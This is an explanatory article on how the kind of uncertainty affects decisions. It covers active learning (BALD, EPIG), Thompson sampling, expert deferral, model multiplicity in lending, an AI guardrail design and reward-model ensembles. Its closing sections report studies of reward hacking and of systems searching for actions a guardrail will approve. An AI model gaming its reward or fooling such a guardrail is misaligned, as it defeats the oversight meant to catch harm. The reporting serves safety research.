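| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A service that ranks films by their average forecast picks films 3 and 4, and there is a 13% chance that the user likes neither. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, at 0.50 each, but every user likes one of them. The service can take this into account only if its model represents both of those forecasts as depending on the same unknown fact about the user.

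*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that forecasts that are perfect for each outcome separately can, in the worst case, lead to decisions no better than random guesses. In practice, *The Neural Testbed* (2021) finds clear differences between learning methods when it scores their predictions of ten outcomes at once.

### The value of one more toss

The kind of uncertainty also matters if you can learn something before you bet. Suppose you may watch one more toss and then call whichever side came up. This raises your chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 for coin A, but only to 502/1,003, or about 0.5005, for coin B. With £1 at stake, the extra toss is worth 20p for A and about a tenth of a penny for B.

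*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes this quantity, the expected fall in the loss of the best action, as a measure of reducible uncertainty. It notes that, for exact Bayesian updating, this is the same as the "expected value of sample information" in older decision theory.

An observation has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose a different bet on coin A wins £2 for heads and loses £1 for tails, and you can accept or decline. At a 0.5 chance of heads, the expected gain is 50p. If you first watch one more toss and it lands tails, the chance drops to 0.4 and the expected gain to 20p. You would still accept, so watching one toss is worth nothing for this bet. Watching three is worth about 3p, because there is a 20% chance that all three land tails, and you would then decline. Coin A's epistemic uncertainty is the same in both bets,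 so that uncertainty alone does not determine how much an observation is worth.

### Choosing which data to collect

Labelling training data often takes money or an expert's time. In active learning, the learner repeatedly chooses an input from an unlabelled pool, obtains its label and updates the model. Choosing the input with the highest total entropy would waste labels on noise, because the total is 1 bit for both A and B and so doesn't distinguish them. A common alternative, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores each input by the epistemic term of the entropy split, which is also the information its label is expected to give about the model. That term is far larger for A than for B, so BALD chooses A.

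But you may not need to know everything you could learn about the model. Suppose there is also a coin C that nobody has ever tossed, and you intend to bet only on coin A. Under the uniform prior, a toss of C has a BALD score of 0.279 bits, the highest of the three, but the result would provide no information about A. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In their example, you need to know a flexible curve only between 0 and 1. As the measurements are spread over increasingly distant points, the information they provide about the whole curve grows without bound, while the information they provide about the range of interest falls to zero.

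Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It requires a distribution of target inputs x*, the ones for which the user wants predictions, and averages the mutual information between the candidate's label and a target's label:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

If the target is the next toss of coin A, a toss of A scores 0.029 bits and tosses of B and C score zero. The 0.029 bits is the 0.0201-nat divergence in the matching bet, converted to bits, because mutual information measures how far the joint forecast for two outcomes diverges from the product of the single forecasts. EPIG therefore cannot be calculated from single forecasts alone. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), David MacKay introduced the same quantity in 1992 under another name.

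Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG often gave better final predictions than BALD. The gain was largest when the pool held many inputs irrelevant to the task, but EPIG still did better when the pool matched the target distribution. In one test of BALD, enlarging the pool made the final model less accurate, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs for BALD to choose. They also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about pictures, in which BALD did no better than random choice until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool.

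Bickford Smith and colleagues argue against the alternative of filtering out irrelevant inputs before using BALD, because it may not be clear at the start which inputs are irrelevant, and because an unusual input can share features with ordinary ones and so be informative about them. EPIG needs examples of the target inputs but not their labels. For example, a hospital could use its own patients' scans as targets and pay for labels only on scans from a public collection.

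BALD can still be useful for choosing data, despite the earlier doubts about mutual information as an estimate of long-run learning. In experiments reported in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, BALD chose better data than total entropy, even though total entropy more accurately estimated how far uncertainty would eventually fall. The paper suggests that BALD is a better guide to what the next label will reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time. A score for choosing data also only has to rank the candidates correctly.

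### Acting on a sampled model

In many problems, the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. Suppose you choose coin A or coin B in each round and win £1 if it lands heads. Coin B is fair, and A's true chance of heads, which you do not know, is 0.75. You always choose the coin with the higher averaged prediction. If your first toss of A lands tails, your forecast for A drops to 0.4, so you switch to B and almost never return, winning 25p less per round on average.

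Thompson sampling avoids this trap by acting on a model drawn at random. In each round, you draw one possible chance of heads for each coin from its posterior, toss the coin with the higher value and update its posterior. After the unlucky toss, A still has a 31% chance of being chosen. With more tosses, its posterior narrows around 0.75 and you choose it almost every time. If its true chance were 0.25, you would soon stop choosing it. The method explores A because A's posterior is wide. Coin B is equally unpredictable, but the method doesn't explore it in this way because its posterior is narrow.

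A developer with an ensemble can use Thompson sampling by picking a member at random in each round, but a learner that keeps only one fitted model has no set of models to pick from. Wen and colleagues describe a version that needs only simulated outcomes drawn from a joint prediction, rather than stored models, and prove that it performs nearly as well as possible if those joint predictions are accurate.

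### Asking, hedging and declining

A person who is unsure can also refuse to decide, and here the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Suppose a wrong call on a coin costs £1, declining to call costs 40p, and an inspection that reveals the coin's exact odds costs 5p. These are the expected costs, assuming that you can still decline after the inspection:

| | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
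| Call without inspecting | 50p | 50p |
| Decline | 40p | 40p |
| Inspect, then call or decline | 35p | 45p |

The best choice is to inspect A and decline B. Inspecting B would almost certainly just confirm that it is close to fair. If you had to bet on B, you could hedge by placing half of an even-money stake on each side, which guarantees that you break even. You could hedge on A too, but you would give up the gain from learning its odds.

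Many systems that pass difficult cases to a person cannot make this distinction. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, explain that such systems often apply a threshold to the model's confidence or to the entropy of its forecast. Both measures have the same value for A as for B. But the distinction matters only if someone can act on it. If no inspection is possible, declining is the best choice for A as well.

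### When equally good models disagree about a person

Suppose two lending models are equally accurate, but one would approve an applicant whom the other would refuse. The lender's choice of model then decides the case. Such conflicts can affect a large share of people, as the figures for COMPAS showed. The lender cannot defend a refusal by saying that its model is more accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) takes up the charge that a refused applicant therefore has grounds to question the decision, a problem that Black, Raghavan and Solon called a "crisis of justifiability".

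One reply is that any consistent rule has to choose among qualified people. An employer with 10 jobs and 25 qualified applicants can fill the jobs in more than 3.2 million ways, and each leaves out 15 qualified people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from Creel and Hellman under which a model is arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes. A near-optimal model serves those purposes, so it is not arbitrary in this sense.

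This reply defends the employer's right to choose, but it does not show that each applicant was treated fairly. Jain and colleagues accept that relying on one model can be unfair, for instance when the same model decides many cases. If ten employers each accept 40% of a group of equally qualified people, 60% of the group are refused everywhere when all the employers use the same model, but only about 0.6% are when each employer chooses independently at random. Creel and Hellman therefore suggest that decision-makers pick a near-optimal model at random. In earlier work, Jain and colleagues proposed randomising decisions only for people about whom the models disagree.

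How much a random choice of model helps depends on how varied the models' selections are. Jain and colleagues compared the models' selections with all equally useful ones, meaning those with the same number of qualified people. If six of ten candidates are qualified and a model fills five places with four of them and one unqualified person, 60 selections are equally useful. In a case study of places in a healthcare programme, selections based on near-optimal models missed many that were equally useful and less discriminatory. The same people still tended to miss out, and averaging the models did not solve the problem.

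They attribute this partly to limited samples of models and to always choosing the people with the best scores. Another cause is that all the models may underrate some qualified people because of biases in the recorded data. The comparison sets a high standard, though, because nobody knows at the time of the decision who is qualified. No method could have identified some of the missed selections from the available features. A lottery weighted by the scores could still make those selections, but it would be somewhat less accurate if the scores are informative.

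Missed alternatives can also matter in law. In the United States, a lender or employer whose model has discriminatory effects can defend the model as a business necessity, but may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose. Some courts have required the defendant to make a reasonable search for one.

Another approach is to send the disputed cases to a person. Banerjee and colleagues propose an audit that scores each case on how far the ensemble's average forecast is from the decision threshold and how much each member's forecast varies when the input's internal representation changes slightly. If the combined score is too low, the case goes to an expert. They count both the correct predictions sent for review unnecessarily and the errors left unchecked. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the audit diverts 150 cases, including 70 of the errors,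 those counts are 80 and 30.

In tests on language tasks and tabular data, auditing an ensemble left substantially fewer errors unchecked than auditing a single model, with only a moderate increase in diversions. But Banerjee and colleagues point out that the audit cannot catch an error on which all the models firmly agree. They also assume that the expert always gets the right answer. This is reasonable when the models have misread a sentence, but not when the question is whether someone will repay a loan, since part of that uncertainty is noise for the expert too. The expert helps most when they can obtain information the models lacked, such as a missing payslip.

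Haghighat and colleagues instead change the models' predictions until they agree. They build on Roth and colleagues' observation that when two models differ substantially about a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group and can be corrected. Suppose one model gives a group of applicants a 20% chance of repaying and another gives them 60%. If 55% of similar applicants in held-out data repaid, the first model is clearly worse. The method moves the first model's forecasts towards the observed outcomes and the models' average forecast, then repeats this for the next pair of models. In their experiments, disagreement often fell close to zero while accuracy remained competitive.

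This corrects real errors when there are enough held-out cases. When there are few, moving forecasts towards a common average can remove the disagreement between models without supplying the missing knowledge, which misleads anyone who uses disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement also does not reveal a bias that the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues add a second step that compares each model with the outcomes of nearby cases.

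A third step replaces training labels that the good models strongly contradict, which can remove noise as if it were error. Among applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, one in twenty will default. If the method relabels all those defaults as repayments, the models learn that such applicants never default.

### Estimating harm before acting

An AI system that chooses actions can face the same problem as the lender, with higher stakes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a system with two equally good explanations of its data, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training objectives don't reward the system for dividing its belief between them, so it may end up fully believing either one. If it settles on the one that doesn't predict harm, it will judge the action safe.

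Averaging over the two explanations avoids this. Suppose the first explanation gives a 20% chance of harm and the second gives none. With equal weights, the estimated chance is 10%, so a system with a 1% limit rejects the action. The same reasoning applies to ambiguous instructions, since an action may be safe on one reading and dangerous on another. Bengio and colleagues add that a system that plans with a single overconfident model will tend to find "false treasures", actions whose benefits exist only in the model.

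"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper acknowledges that researchers have so far tried the necessary methods only on short theories in specific domains. Anyone making the argument for this approach also has to specify which explanations ordinary training discards, as the network trained on many coins' records showed. Averaging over a list of explanations helps only if at least one plausible explanation on it predicts the harm.

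For a single action, this guardrail, like the bettor, needs only the averaged probability. The source of the uncertainty matters when the action is repeated. If each use independently has a 10% chance of causing harm, 100 uses will almost certainly cause some. If there is instead a 10% chance that the action always causes harm and a 90% chance that it never does, one trial shows which is true. A small, reversible trial is then very valuable, but if the first failure is catastrophic, there is no chance to apply what it revealed.

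Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, later gave formal results about such a system. The first is that overconfidence becomes rare with enough training. The share of questions on which the predictor assigns an answer, say, more than 95% probability while the exact Bayesian posterior assigns it less than 90% falls towards zero. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on almost all the questions it will receive, so errors of more than five percentage points must become rare. The paper acknowledges that the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. These could be the ones that matter most to a guardrail, especially if another system searches for actions that the guardrail will approve.

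The second result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper describes the theorem as algebraic once such a C exists. It does not measure either number, but argues that both should be small because the harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

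This theorem addresses hidden goals, not the ignorance that motivated the 2025 argument. It does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior instead of the truth, so if the data do not reveal a hazard, the posterior may not reflect it either. The framework also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be false for a system that warns of approaching storms, for example.

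### Reward models that share their errors

Reward models provide a practical test of whether combining several learned judgements prevents this kind of failure. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it learns to score how much people would like an answer. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Because the reward model makes mistakes, this training can raise scores while making the answers worse, a problem known as reward hacking. An obvious defence is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score.

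In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued that such ensembles are effective. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion using preferences collected from people instead of generated by a model. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and several real examples of it persisted because the members made similar errors. If every member scores a list one point too high, their average and minimum scores are also one point too high. The paper also points out that reward models built on the same pretrained network can reveal uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not uncertainty about what that network learned.

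Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need and explained part of their benefit. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that share most of one network or average several models' weights, and reports a finding that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in the last layer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on a reward model also scores well on the true reward if the two rewards are close enough, and calculates how fast an ensemble's average approaches the true reward.

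Averaging reward models can remove only the errors they do not share. Suppose each model has an average squared error of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a mistake they all share and 0.7 from independent mistakes. The error of the average is 0.44 with five models and 0.307 with 100, and it never falls below 0.3. A language model trained for long enough against the average can still exploit the shared mistake.

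*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure in a related setting, where other language models judged the answers. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the researchers could check the true accuracy. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found strategies that earned reward from all the evaluators.

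These results show that a developer cannot assume an ensemble contains the explanation that predicts the harm. They do not refute the argument for averaging over every plausible explanation, because a handful of similar models is a poor sample of those explanations. A better sample would not help with errors in the human judgements. If the people who compared the answers consistently preferred confident ones, right or wrong, every reward model that fits their choices will learn the same preference.
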